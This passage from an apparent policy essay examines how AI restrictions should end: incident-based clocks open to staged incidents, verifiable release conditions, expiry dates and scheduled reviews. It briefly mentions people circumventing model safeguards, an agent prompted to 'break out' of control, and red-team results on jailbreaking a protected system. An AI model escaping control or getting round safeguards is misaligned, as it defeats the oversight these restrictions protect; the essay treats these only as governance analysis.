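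If the clock restarts after every incident, people can easily prolong a restriction by staging incidents. Suppose a law lifts a restriction after 12 months without a serious incident, and genuine incidents happen at random about once a year. The restriction will then last 1.7 years on average. Adding one staged incident a year, also at random, extends that to about 3.2 years, and staging one every eleven months can keep the restriction in place forever.

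A loose definition of "incident" would also keep a restriction in place, even without sabotage. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, more than one a day, and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If a law required a year with no such entries before lifting a restriction, the restriction would probably never be lifted.

Investigators can limit the problem by asking what they can learn from an incident about the restricted models. If somebody stages an attack by getting around a model's safeguards, the weakness is real and the developer should have to fix it, even though the motive is dishonest. If somebody secretly tells an agent to break out and then presents the escape as the agent's own idea, the event is very weak evidence about what agents do unprompted. An incident shortly before a review should therefore start an investigation with a deadline instead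 of automatically extending the restriction. Grouping incidents by cause also prevents a saboteur's repeated use of one trick from counting as many separate incidents.

### How the restrictions of 2026 compare

Neither of the year's best-known restrictions depended on a quiet period. The June export controls ended in return for promises from Anthropic, such as reporting malicious activity. A government can check whether a company files its reports, but a promise to report is not evidence that anyone has closed the loophole that worried officials. The department may have had unpublished evidence of this, and its ability to reimpose the controls made relying on promises less risky.

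OpenAI's condition for resuming training after its September pause is that it be "confident" in additional safeguards. In Finke's terms, this condition could track the risk well but is almost impossible for outsiders to verify. It rightly concerns the safeguards, and OpenAI knows its own systems better than any inspector. But outsiders can't observe whether OpenAI is confident, and the company has a reason to decide that it is, because it loses money every day until then.

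OpenAI could make the condition for lifting a restriction verifiable by naming the safeguards, the tests they must pass and an outside group that has to confirm the results. Even then, passing once wouldn't be enough. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people did so within five days. A release test should resemble the conditions the model will face afterwards, and the regulator should be able to restore the restriction quickly if the safeguards fail in use.

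A restriction can also end because it has stopped being useful. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted development alone, China would take about a year to catch up. If China sped up, the group would let American companies take more risk. That may be a good reason to relax a limit, but it isn't evidence that the models have become safer, and officials should have to say whether they are relaxing a limit because of competition or because the models are safer.

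### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date is the easiest release condition to verify, and it ends an emergency measure even if everyone forgets to repeal it. The AI Kill Switch Act would set no such date for its orders. But an expiry date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. AI Futures Project worries that computing power left unused under an international agreement could make AI progress extremely fast once the agreement collapsed. A known date also lets lobbyists time their pressure.

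Arms control offers mixed precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships for a minimum of about 14 years, after which any member could end it with two years' notice, and Japan eventually did. The United States and Russia extended their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, only days before it was due to expire in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out, and the treaty has now expired.

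Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely continue. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement being about to build a frontier data centre. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of such a data centre has taken about that long.

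Restricting first and defining the exit later is reasonable when nobody yet knows what adequate safety looks like. The weakness is that extending the agreement at the end of its term requires consent. A government that wants the limits to end could refuse both the proposed conditions and the extension, and the limits would lapse however dangerous the models were. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of members could be enough to move to the next phase, which would at least remove some of the vetoes.

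National laws also need to specify what happens to a restriction if nobody decides. Congress failed to act on AI for most of 2026, and a deadlocked legislature will leave the default in place whether or not it makes sense. An emergency order based on one disputed incident should expire by default, perhaps after 60 days, unless the regulator publishes evidence for renewing it. A limit on models that could do irreversible harm should continue until the developer meets the release condition, with a review every six months at which the developer can show that it has.

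Reviews work better if they can relax a limit in steps, as Finke's rising cap would. Each increase gives people experience with slightly more capable models, which makes the incident record more relevant to the next decision. Each step has to be small enough that a mistake is survivable, and inspectors need enough time between steps to see what happened after the last one.
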